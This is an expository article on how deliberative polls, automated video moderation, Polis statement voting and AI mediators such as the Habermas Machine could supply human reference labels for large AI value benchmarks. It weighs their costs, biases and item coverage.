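# Using online and automated deliberation to label large benchmarks of AI values

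## Why deliberation covers few questions and value benchmarks need thousands

A value benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios, called items, that researchers put to a language model to learn which values its answers favor. Some items are survey questions about taxes or religion, and others are moral dilemmas. To score the model, researchers usually need a human reference answer for each item, either the option that judges picked or the spread of answers that a sample of people gave.

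People mostly give these answers quickly and alone. The alternative is deliberation, a structured discussion in which people hear information and opposing reasons before giving a judgment. Political scientists have organized such discussions among samples of ordinary citizens since the 1990s, and some AI researchers now treat the results as a standard for judging AI systems. But a group gets through only a handful of questions in an hour, and many current benchmarks hold thousands of items.

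### What a human reference answer does

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, test how well models predict the answers of groups of people, and their scoring rule makes the role of the reference easy to see. In one of their items a train will kill five people unless you flip a switch, which sends it down a side track where it will kill two. Call the human distribution of answers $P$, the model's predicted distribution $Q$, and an even spread over the options $U$. In its basic form the score is

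$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect match scores 100, and a prediction no better than an even spread scores 0. (The published scores divide by an average over the whole dataset, because the basic formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

Suppose 80% of people would flip the switch and the model predicts 60%. The two distances are 0.2 and 0.3, so the model scores 33. If the same people discussed the case first and only 60% would then flip the switch, the same prediction would score 100. The model did not change, so its score depends on who supplies $P$ and under what conditions.

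Some benchmark builders take their references from existing surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a benchmark made from US opinion polls. It used polls because survey experts had already chosen the topics, worded the questions carefully and polled the general public. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built *SocioBench* from an international social survey covering more than 30 countries.

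Other builders rely on annotators. For *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a government ban, a father who opposes any change of trade, and peers who threaten a boycott. Each dilemma comes with four possible actions, and annotators mark the one that best fits "universal values". That action counts one and a half times as much as the others in the score. For *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, crowdworkers (people paid online to do short tasks) wrote the examples and labels, and other crowdworkers checked them by majority vote. The builders discarded examples on which the checkers split. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes many of the contested items, those on which people disagree before any discussion, where discussion would have been most useful.

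A benchmark can include reference answers without marking one as better. In *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each task requires an AI agent to favor one of two values, and psychologists vetted a reference course of action for each side. The benchmark measures which value an agent favors. Determining which value it should favor would require adding a human judgment to every task.

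### Why some want a considered judgment

The case against quick answers developed in response to Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of those judgments came from educated US crowdworkers, and that critics objected both to the narrow pool and to presenting the model as a source of moral judgment instead of a record of what those people thought. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a direct reply to the Delphi work, objects to averaging the judgments at all. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox is useful because the ox has a weight, but nobody can check a moral judgment that way. The paper calls turning the average into a norm "populism without democracy", since the majority gets its way and nobody gets to take part or argue back. The practice continues despite the criticism. *Representational alignment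 yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) takes its human moral reference from 251,334 crowd judgments, each by a single annotator.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) makes the case for deliberation. The benchmark was built to judge how chatbots influence their users' opinions, but the same reasons also apply to labeling. People can accept a fair procedure without agreeing beforehand on the right answer. Participants meet facts and objections they would otherwise have missed. If they change their minds, they do so mainly because of reasons they themselves recognize.

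Discussion changes people's answers. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online events that Stanford ran with Meta, and compared people who deliberated with a control group who only answered the survey twice. Deliberation changed people's positions relative to one another more than re-answering did on 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other. It did not reliably produce agreement, as disagreement grew on 39% of the questions in the first event and 9% in the second. A reference drawn from deliberation will therefore often have to be a distribution of answers rather than a single verdict.

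Unlike a bare label, deliberation also leaves a record of reasons. Benchmark accuracy conflates whether a model and human annotators reach the same moral verdict with whether they give similar reasons for it, and *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) separates the two.

Deliberation does not guarantee correct answers. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts still choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that the practice comes from Western liberal democracy. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that anyone who defends public input by its results must show that it can produce better decisions about AI, and that rule by the knowledgeable could not produce them too. The defensible claim is only that a deliberated answer is better informed than a quick one, and that people who dislike it have less reason to dismiss it.

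### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Both are mini-publics, groups chosen largely by lot to resemble a population and brought together to deliberate. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe how one usually runs. A representative sample, typically 200 to 300 people for an in-person event, answers a survey. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups under moderators who don't share their own views, and question a panel of experts. At the end they take the survey again, and nobody asks them to reach agreement.

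A control group usually answers both surveys without deliberating, so researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of time and of being asked twice. *America in One Room* (2025) reports on a poll in Philadelphia in June 2025, in which 175 Pennsylvania voters deliberated over a long weekend and another 502 served as controls.

Members of a citizens' assembly typically meet over several weekends, hear from experts and advocates, work in facilitated groups, and vote on written recommendations. This process suits a legislature facing one hard issue better than it suits a benchmark, because the recommendations are text about a policy, while each benchmark item needs an answer in the benchmark's format.

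Either format can spend days on a single question. South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll, which *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reanalyzes, included a three-day session on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors.

### The two counts side by side

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video system moderated by software instead of a person, is about as fast as spoken deliberation gets. A group of 8 to 15 people meets for an hour and typically covers 3 to 6 agenda items. Each item gets at most 10 to 20 minutes, because introductions and drafting questions for experts also take up part of the hour.

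Gelauff and colleagues list 54 events on the platform with at least 100 participants, from April 2020 to December 2025. These events had about 130 sessions in total. At 3 to 6 agenda items per session, that makes roughly 400 to 800 items discussed in nearly six years. The true number is probably near the low end, because some agendas recur and the events with published agendas averaged three or four items per session.

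The number of usable results is even smaller, because answers go out of date. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues wanted recent US results on questions whose circumstances had not changed, and were left with 65 proposals from four polls. They dropped topics such as immigration because too much had happened since people discussed them.

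Value benchmarks have far more questions than deliberations cover. OpinionQA has 1,442, according to *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025). *ABench* (2026), which tests whether models keep to Chinese cultural values under adversarial questioning, has 2,895.

| Benchmark | Source | Items | What answers are held against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocioBench | Wang and colleagues | 555 | Answers of survey respondents |
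| OpinionQA | *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* | 1,442 | Answers of survey respondents |
| ABench | *ABench* | 2,895 | Chinese cultural values |
| Agent-ValueBench | Dong and colleagues | 4,335 | Two vetted courses of action per task |
| SimBench | Hu and colleagues | 7,167 | Answer distributions from 20 datasets |
| D2VBench | Hao and colleagues | 10,000 | Option chosen by annotators |
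| JETHICS, virtue ethics part only | *JETHICS* | 19,920 | Crowdworkers' labels, checked by majority vote |

The benchmarks that Hao and colleagues compare vary widely in size. MoralBench has 162 items, which a determined organizer could cover, while the largest, a set of trolley problems in 107 languages, has 98,400. One group labeling D2VBench at six items an hour would need about 1,670 hours, or forty-two working weeks, and the labels would reflect the views of only a dozen people.

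### Discussed items and post-deliberation answers

The size of the gap depends on what counts as covering a question. A deliberated label is the reference answer to an item, or the distribution of answers, given by people who discussed that item. A post-deliberation answer is one that people give to a survey question after deliberating on a topic, whether or not they discussed that exact question. Most of the large numbers that organizers report are counts of post-deliberation answers.

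Meta's 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in virtual-reality spaces had 71 opinion questions in its survey but 11 items on its agenda. Goyal and colleagues could not match the questions cleanly to the discussions, so they left this forum out when they studied how the content of a discussion relates to changes in opinion. They instead used a 2021 event with US colleges, where eight survey questions corresponded directly to the eight agenda items, and set aside that event's questions on related issues.

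The same correction applies to the best-known figure in the field, the 72 questions on climate and energy that CDDRL's *Together For Our Planet* (2021) reports from a poll of 962 Americans. According to the platform's records, a typical participant had four sessions and five hours of scheduled group time. If each session had the usual 3 to 6 agenda items, the groups discussed 12 to 24 items in total. Discussing the 72 questions one by one would have left about four minutes for each. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) also uses 72 questions, but they come from a different poll, held in 2019, and cover five policy areas from healthcare to foreign policy.

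Post-deliberation answers are still useful. Three of the proposals in DeliberationBench concern whether a chatbot should draw on a user's past conversations: one without telling the user, one after telling the user, and one after telling the user and allowing deletion. A group that has spent fifteen minutes on the subject can reasonably answer all three. The 2022 forum collected between six and seven answers for every agenda item. At that ratio, D2VBench would take about 260 hours instead of 1,670.

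That saving depends on a benchmark's items clustering the way survey questions do, and dilemmas may not. Hao and colleagues generated their 10,000 scenarios from 158 value concepts, about 63 per concept, and one group could discuss all 158 concepts in under thirty hours. But it is far from clear that an hour's discussion of environmental safety prepares anyone to judge the pesticide dealer's dilemma, which also involves his father, his customers and the threat of bankruptcy. An answer given after deliberation is good evidence of considered judgment only to the extent that the discussion was relevant to the question.

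### Fishkin's trilemma and a further demand

Fishkin argued that three democratic goods are hard to achieve together: broad participation, real deliberation, and political equality, meaning that everyone's view counts the same. Elections provide participation and equality, but most voters do not deliberate. An open online forum can let anyone join the discussion, but organized and talkative people then dominate it. A mini-public provides deliberation and equality among its members, but excludes almost everyone else.

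Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, traded depth of discussion for wide participation. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a thousand people contributed through Polis, a website where participants propose short statements and vote on one another's, and the researchers distilled the result into 75 principles for a language model. These principles don't determine how those people would answer any particular dilemma.

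A benchmark adds a demand that the trilemma leaves out, the number of questions. The time a project consumes, in participant-hours (one hour spent in deliberation by one person), is roughly

$$H = Q \times n \times t$$

for $Q$ separately discussed items, $n$ people per item and $t$ hours on each. Participation pushes $n$ up and deliberation pushes $t$ up. Equality constrains who sits in the room and who gets to speak. Existing polls keep $Q$ small and spend nearly everything on $n$: Meta's 2022 forum put 7,863 people into 890 rooms, and the whole enterprise covered those same 11 agenda items. In November 2026 *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) still found a substantial gap in tools for bringing plural human values into AI at scale.

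Five methods might narrow the gap. One is an automated moderator, software that gives participants turns to speak, keeps time, prompts quiet participants and moves the group through its agenda. More groups can meet at once because each no longer needs a trained moderator, though the discussion within each group is no faster.

In written, asynchronous discussion, people contribute when they choose, so they do not all need to be present at the same time. These discussions often use an AI mediator, a language model that drafts, summarizes or revises text for the group.

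Organizers could also divide the items among many groups, so that each extra group adds questions instead of repeating them. Fewer people would then decide each label. Researchers would also lose information about how people's answers to different questions relate to each other, which they can see only if the same people answer many items. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows that a model can agree well with average human answers while failing to reproduce these relationships.

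Another option is to deliberate only some items, presumably the contested ones, and keep quick answers for the rest. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar approach in vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation process, where participants began with the five statements that had most divided voters in an earlier online vote.

The most ambitious method is to have a model predict the remaining verdicts from the items that people did discuss. If the predictions were good, this would remove the limit on $Q$. In an early test of a related idea, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built AI agents from the records of real respondents in the Korean reactor poll, but the agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions later changed.

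## How automated moderation runs live video groups

In *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), the organizer Alice Siu said that training thousands of human moderators for online deliberation would be too hard. The browser-based Stanford Online Deliberation Platform uses software to do most of a moderator's job.

### Rooms and turns

Participants go to a shared web address at the starting time. The software fills one room at a time, ideally with 8 to 15 people picked at random from those who have arrived. Gelauff and colleagues originally planned for organizers to assign people in advance, but unpredictable turnout made it hard to keep rooms about the same size.

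Assigning people to rooms as they arrive tends to put latecomers together in the last rooms to fill, so those rooms are not quite random samples of the participants. This hardly matters for a poll that pools all its rooms, but it could bias a benchmark label based on a single room.

After a short tutorial and a round of introductions, the discussion starts. Only one person speaks at a time. Everyone else is muted and can press a button to join a queue that the whole room can see. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds by default, and a speaker who wants more time rejoins the back of the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, during which the speaker's clock stops, and must then wait another 15 seconds before interrupting again. People mostly interrupt to report sound problems or ask for urgent clarification. In early tests, the visible queue worked better than a weighted one, which shared turns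 slightly more equally but was harder to follow.

The software also prompts people to speak. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, a message appears on everyone's screen. A person who has not spoken for a set time, typically 180 seconds, gets one privately. Some messages are simple requests for an opinion, and others present the agenda argument the group has discussed least. The software skips some prompts at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of prompting.

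From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept the prompts from appearing, although the logs recorded them as shown. Thirteen of the platform's 54 large events took place in those months, and anyone using the logs to study prompts would need to exclude those events. The fault might have lasted a year because groups managed well enough without prompts, or only because nobody was checking that the prompts appeared.

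### Dividing the hour

Before the session, the organizer gives each agenda item a planned length. When item $i$ begins, the software works out its allotted time again:

$$a_i = (T - 15)\,\frac{d_i}{\sum_{j \ge i} d_j}$$

Here $T$ is the number of minutes left in the session, $d_i$ is the planned length of item $i$, and the sum covers the current item and all later ones. The 15 minutes are for drafting questions to experts and are left out if the organizer skips that phase.

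In a one-hour session with four equal items, instructions take about 5 minutes and the questions 15, which leaves roughly 40 minutes, or 10 per item. If the group finishes the first item in 6 minutes, the other three get just over 11 minutes each. If the first item takes 12 minutes, the others get just over 9 each.

Any participant can start a private vote on whether to move on. The item ends if at least two people, and more than half of those who respond, vote in favor. In a room of twelve where only three people respond, two can end the discussion. At 90% and again at 100% of the allotted time, the software prompts the group to say whether it has covered all the arguments. At 120%, it ends the item automatically after letting the people already in the queue speak. The last item ends at 100%.

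These rules can leave less time for later items. A group that overruns as far as it can on every item spends 12 minutes on the first and less than 7 on the fourth. A benchmark builder would want to vary the order of the dilemmas between rooms so that the same one is not always cut short.

Even when a discussion runs on schedule, ten minutes fits only about thirteen full turns, so each person in a room of twelve speaks roughly once per item. The resulting label would come from people who had listened to ten minutes of argument and made one short contribution.

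### Choosing questions for the experts

In the final 15 minutes, each participant can submit a question for a panel of experts, and everyone ranks the submissions. The software combines the rankings by Borda score, which gives each question points for its place in each ranking. With three questions, first place earns two points, second place one, and last place none.

Suppose nine people rank questions A, B and C:

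| Ranking | People | Points to A | Points to B | Points to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 12 | 7 |

B wins even though A has the most first-place votes, because five of the nine people ranked A last. The group then edits the questions in order of score, since time may run out before it reaches them all. It ranks them again to choose one for the panel, and once more to choose a second. The separate vote helps the group avoid sending the panel two versions of the same question.

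The Borda score applies only to these questions. Participants still answer the final survey on the issue itself individually. An organizer could skip the question phase to free enough time for another item or two, but participants would then have no say in what the experts address.

### What AI does and what people do

The rules described so far need only clocks, queues and vote counts. AI transcribes the speech, estimates whether each contribution is toxic or off topic, and tracks which arguments the group has covered. After the session, it can merge the questions from all the rooms into a short list for the experts within minutes.

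Supervisors decide what to do about abuse. When a toxicity score passes a threshold, the software polls the other people in the room and reports the result to a supervisor, who can message the speaker, mute them for a while or block them. The rule was harsher in 2020, when, according to Stanford HAI, the software cut a speaker off for a few minutes if a majority of those polled found them offensive. Supervisors also decide when rooms start and help any that get stuck, while a helpdesk handles technical problems. An event without human moderators still needs staff, but a few people can watch many rooms.

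The software does not summarize the discussion, correct false statements or push for agreement. Stanford's guidelines for human moderators contain similar limits, because a moderator who corrects or rephrases people can influence what they conclude. As a result, a confident falsehood may go uncorrected unless another participant, the briefing or an expert addresses it. The software also cannot sense tension in a group as a good human moderator can.

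*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison, in which a Japanese event on the platform performed on par with an earlier in-person event on a very similar topic. Later trials tested more directly whether opinions change in the same way and whether people speak more equally.

### Language models that join the conversation

A language model could do much more than keep time. The best evidence for letting it do so comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three chose among job candidates by text chat. Each person held some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In some groups, a model that had not been given the right answer summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against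 early favorites. All three members agreed on the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without a model.

That is a large gain, and part of it might carry over to moral questions, since people also bring different facts and experiences to those. But a moral dilemma, unlike the hiring task, has no best candidate to check the result against. The odds of a unanimous vote were also more than four times as high in groups with a model. This is mostly good in a hiring task that pays a bonus for unanimously choosing the right person, but in a value benchmark it would hide real disagreement if people went along with the group without changing their minds.

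*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with no correct answer. Groups of three chatted for five minutes about how to divide real money among charities, with or without a model as facilitator. In the main comparison, with 675 people, the models did not significantly increase agreement, though most groups already agreed closely and had little room to improve. The models did change where the money went, and one version of the facilitator lowered the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 percentage points. Transcripts suggest that the models kept repeating the splits people had proposed, which gave unusual proposals more weight.

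Participants still preferred having the model. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participants took turns no more equally than before. In a smaller experiment that compared models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words per discussion while the three people together wrote 116.

The analysis of the charity shifts was exploratory, and a five-minute text chat is very different from an hour-long video discussion. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes the same pattern across recent live studies, but it relies partly on this study. Speech might make the problem worse. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) warns that an AI's summary can become the official account of what matters, and that spoken interventions carry more authority than written ones.

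The restrained design is safer for labeling. On an item with two options, a shift of 5.5 points adds an error of 5.5 points to the reference answer. Human moderators also influence their groups, but hundreds of them will not all push in the same direction. A single model running every room might push every group the same way, and adding more rooms would not average out the error. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests less intrusive roles, such as helping a human moderator draft statements or helping individuals learn about the topic before the group meets. A model that tutors people privately can still lead them toward a conclusion, so organizers would need to check its explanations too.

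### More rooms, the same agenda

By the end of 2025, more than 30,000 people had deliberated on the platform. Its largest event, Meta's 2022 forum, drew 7,863 people from 32 countries. They spent a total of 19,060 hours in rooms that averaged about eleven people. Human moderation would have required trained moderators for 1,736 scheduled room-hours in 19 languages. Published results cover fewer people because organizers count only those who completed surveys both before and after deliberating. Meta reports a sample of 6,488.

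Once the software exists, adding a room costs the organizers little beyond recruiting and paying its participants. The forum's rooms all shared one agenda, so the organizers could use the same materials in every room, but a benchmark would need new materials for each of its thousands of items.

### Every item needs a briefing

The forum's 11 agenda items covered 56 policy proposals, which came with background information and arguments for and against (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*). An advisory committee vetted the material. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process for 38 proposals at a 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave, with video versions of the briefing.

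The process still depends on people to check the briefing for balance and accuracy. Outside academics and nonprofit organizations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, did this for the November 2025 forum about AI agents described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The forum had 503 participants from the United States and India.

*Participatory Methods Toolkit*, a manual for organizers (Elliott, 2005), lists this preparation among the most time-consuming parts of a deliberative poll. Organizers gather positions from different sides, write several drafts and test them on ordinary people. Advisers put their names on the final version to vouch for its balance. According to the manual, this care is needed because the framing of an issue often determines how people discuss it.

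Automated moderation makes the briefing even more important. The arguments on the screen keep a group on topic when there is no human moderator, and the software draws some of its prompts for quiet participants from them. Without vetted arguments, the software can do little more than manage the speaking queue and keep time.

At 56 proposals per event, the 10,000 dilemmas in D2VBench would need about 180 briefings the size of the 2022 one. That probably overstates the work, because an everyday dilemma needs less background than rules for virtual reality. The pesticide dealer's case might take a paragraph on the ban and what it costs to change trades. But each dilemma has four possible actions, and a fair briefing would give at least one good argument for each, so someone would have to write at least 40,000 arguments and then have them translated. The platform can handle four options because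 it can display considerations without sorting them into pros and cons.

### Having AI draft the agendas

Language models could write 40,000 short arguments quickly, and Gelauff and colleagues suggest using them to draft agendas for human experts to vet. But at 15 minutes per dilemma, vetting D2VBench would take one expert 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A committee of five who all read everything would need 12,500 hours in total. Checking a random sample would take much less time and give some idea of how often the drafts are biased, but most participants would then discuss material that no expert had read.

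A biased draft can be hard to spot, especially when it leaves out an argument. The closest evidence is about summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models tend to underrepresent minority positions when they summarize people's views. A model that lists the main considerations in a dilemma could easily underrepresent them too.

Models can also supply arguments that people overlook. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) used AI personas to represent absent groups in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants heard perspectives they had not considered, though they found some responses too general. This suggests having people write the first draft and then asking a model what they left out. That is slower than having the model draft first, but less likely to let the model set the framing.

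Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that whoever selects the arguments voters see has much of the power over the result. They want arguments selected by a public rule whose output anyone can recompute, and would use language models only to prepare material that people can inspect and correct before it is used. A fully vetted AI draft would meet that second condition. The live prompts are harder to check because the choice of argument depends on how software interprets a conversation still in progress.

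A value benchmark can also become circular. If a model writes the briefing arguments that people discuss, its values may influence their answers, which then become the standard for scoring models. That model, or a closely related one, could score well partly because it helped shape the standard. Having people who disagree with one another vet the arguments would reduce this risk, as would using drafts from several unrelated models.

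Organizers could also measure how AI-drafted briefings affect answers before relying on them. They could randomly assign rooms to discuss the same dilemma with either a human-written or an AI-drafted briefing, and compare the answers. They would need at least two independent human briefings per dilemma, because two careful people would also frame it differently. They could then check whether switching from a human briefing to the AI draft changes the answers more than switching between human briefings does.

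## How written and asynchronous deliberation works at scale

A video discussion requires about a dozen people to be free at the same hour. Written discussion can avoid this because participants can read one another's arguments when they have time. The main written methods are forums, voting on short statements, and AI mediation. For each method, a benchmark builder needs to know whether participants answer one another's reasons or only register their own views, and whether the process produces an answer to a particular benchmark item.

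### Forums

In a forum, the organizer posts a question, and people reply to it and to one another over several days, producing a set of threads. Deliberation platforms often add upvotes, downvotes and simple polls, according to *Toward building deliberative digital media*.

Forums give people the most room to respond to one another's reasons. A participant can ask what someone meant, offer a counterexample, and come back days later with a different opinion. The same freedom makes the result hard to use. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* describes uneven participation and long, disorganized threads as common problems.

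The threads don't contain a label either, so the organizer has to add a poll at the end and decide whose answers count as deliberated. Many participants will do more than open the page once but less than write ten posts, and it won't be clear whether they qualify. If a forum had 10,000 dilemmas, most of its threads would probably stay empty unless the organizer paid people to post.

### Statement voting in Polis

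Polis, the website used for Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment, doesn't let participants reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the organizer writes an open prompt and can add a few starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time, vote agree, disagree or pass, and can add statements of their own. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, says in *Polis* that a statement must be under 140 characters and a conversation can hold hundreds of thousands of people.

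The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, counting agree as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. It fills each blank with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes. It then uses principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few, to place the remaining people on a two-dimensional map, where those who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five opinion groups.

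To find common ground, Polis scores each statement $c$ by multiplying its estimated support across the groups:

$$C(c) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A(g,c)}{2 + N(g,c)}$$

$N(g,c)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on statement $c$, and $A(g,c)$ is the number who agreed with it. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted.

Suppose 98 people in one group and 38 in another vote on two statements. The first gets 79 agree votes from the larger group and 7 from the smaller, and the second gets 59 and 23. A plain count favors the first by 86 to 82. Polis scores the first at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the second at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The second scores higher because most people in each group agreed with it.

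In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, nearly 2,000 people took part and about 100 of them wrote statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained. The voters split into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. The wording of statements considerably affected how people voted. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve.

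*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements in Polis data did not have broader support, even though each side could read them in its own way. It scored each statement by its support in whichever of two groups liked it less.

Participants in Polis mostly register views. They can respond to an argument by writing a new statement, but the software sends it out in semi-random order without linking it to the argument, whose author may never see it. The designers left out direct replies deliberately. Connor (2026) quotes a co-founder, Colin Megill, in *Computing consensus* giving two reasons on different occasions: most people on social media read without writing, and votes without replies form a table that machines analyze well. Connor objects that consensus then becomes a pattern in the votes instead of something people reach by talking. A Dutch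 civic association gave up on Polis after one experiment because its members could see no connection between the statements that supposedly made up their consensus.

Polis is poorly suited to labeling a benchmark, though an organizer could enter the items as starting statements and use the votes as labels. The pesticide dealer's dilemma from D2VBench would not fit within the 140-character limit. Its four possible actions would become separate statements, and a participant could agree with three of them or none. Small and colleagues also warn against narrow yes-or-no prompts and against using Polis to rank options.

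The people who vote on a given statement are also not a random sample of the participants. Early visitors miss later statements unless they return, and people who keep voting for an hour affect far more statements than those who stop early. The software also shows some statements more often than others. All else equal, a statement with no votes is up to 81 times as likely to appear next as one with very many votes. This makes sense for exploring opinion, but it leaves the statements with uneven samples. An organizer could assign statements at random instead, but the result would be very close to an ordinary survey, in which people judge each statement after reading only that statement.

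Polis seems more useful earlier, for collecting arguments. Ordinary people would supply reasons for the briefing by answering an open prompt such as "What should the dealer take into account?" Their votes would show which reasons matter to which group. Each conversation needs dozens of people and tens of statements, so this might work for a family of related dilemmas, but it would hardly be practical for each of 10,000 dilemmas.

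*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explored using language models to moderate and summarize Polis conversations. Connor recounts that in one of its experiments, Anthropic's Claude wrote new statements meant to win participants' agreement. Drafting such statements is the central step when an AI mediates the deliberation.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like a human mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes a text they might all accept.

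Groups of about five people worked through three questions in an hour, at roughly 15 minutes each. The questions were about public policy, for example whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question:

1. Everyone had five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model read the opinions and drafted many candidate statements for the group.
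3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person had written. Software treated these predictions as ballots in a simulated election and passed on the leading candidates.
4. The participants ranked those candidates themselves. They then wrote private critiques of the winner.
5. The models drafted and selected revised statements, using the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. The participants ranked these too, and finally chose between the original winner and the revised one.

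*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that people ranked four statements at a time and that the elections used the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats every other head to head wins, and a further rule covers cases where no candidate does.

The method tends to favor compromises. Suppose five people rank three statements. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but B beats A by three votes to two and C by the same margin, so B wins. The method also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when a model can produce dozens of them.

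Because the first election runs on predictions, the group sees only the drafts that the second model predicts it will like. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, with extra training for the task. Tessler and colleagues found that these models outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model that was given only instructions. Current models are much stronger, so that result may no longer hold.

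### What the mediation experiments found

The team compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator, with training and a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, but the mediators were amateurs and the comparison left out the critique stage. Critiques seem to help, since people in three later sets of groups preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, groups ranked revisions higher when the model was given their critiques than when it was not, so they did not prefer revisions just because they came last.

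The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Eight points is a modest change. If nobody is neutral, eight points means about four people in a hundred moved to the larger side of their group. Groups can also move in opposite directions, so agreement can rise within groups while the pooled distribution of answers, which a benchmark would use, barely changes.

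In a control experiment, another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their level of agreement did not change. Reading other people's opinions was evidently not enough, and something about seeing a proposed common position moved people toward agreement. The effect may not depend on the AI, because an exploratory analysis found that groups converged in much the same way on rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

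The team repeated the procedure with a sample of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement rose again, and on some questions the sample as a whole moved in one direction. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert testimony or fact-finding. Participants had only the facts that they and others in their group brought, and the machine does not check them.

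### Getting a label out of AI mediation

The group statement is a poor label because it may not answer the question. A group asked whether to lower the voting age could endorse a statement that calls for better civics lessons and takes no position on the age. The usable output is the responses to the survey in which each participant privately rated a position on the question, before and after the session. For the pesticide dealer question, the survey would ask people to pick one of the four actions, and their final answers would form a distribution.

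Used this way, the method produces labels for many specific items. The three main sets of groups completed 1,047 rounds, each with one group and one question, compared with the roughly 400 to 800 agenda items discussed on Stanford's platform in nearly six years. The team had also prepared about 5,500 distinct questions, a set the size of a value benchmark, which a language model drafted and people vetted. However, the 1,047 rounds do not correspond to 1,047 distinct questions, and each gives only about five people's answers.

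Participants criticize a draft, and the rest of the group sees their criticisms only as the model rewords them. They cannot ask one another follow-up questions. If the model leaves an unusual argument out of its draft, no one else sees it. The measurements of minority influence are reassuring, though, because people in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

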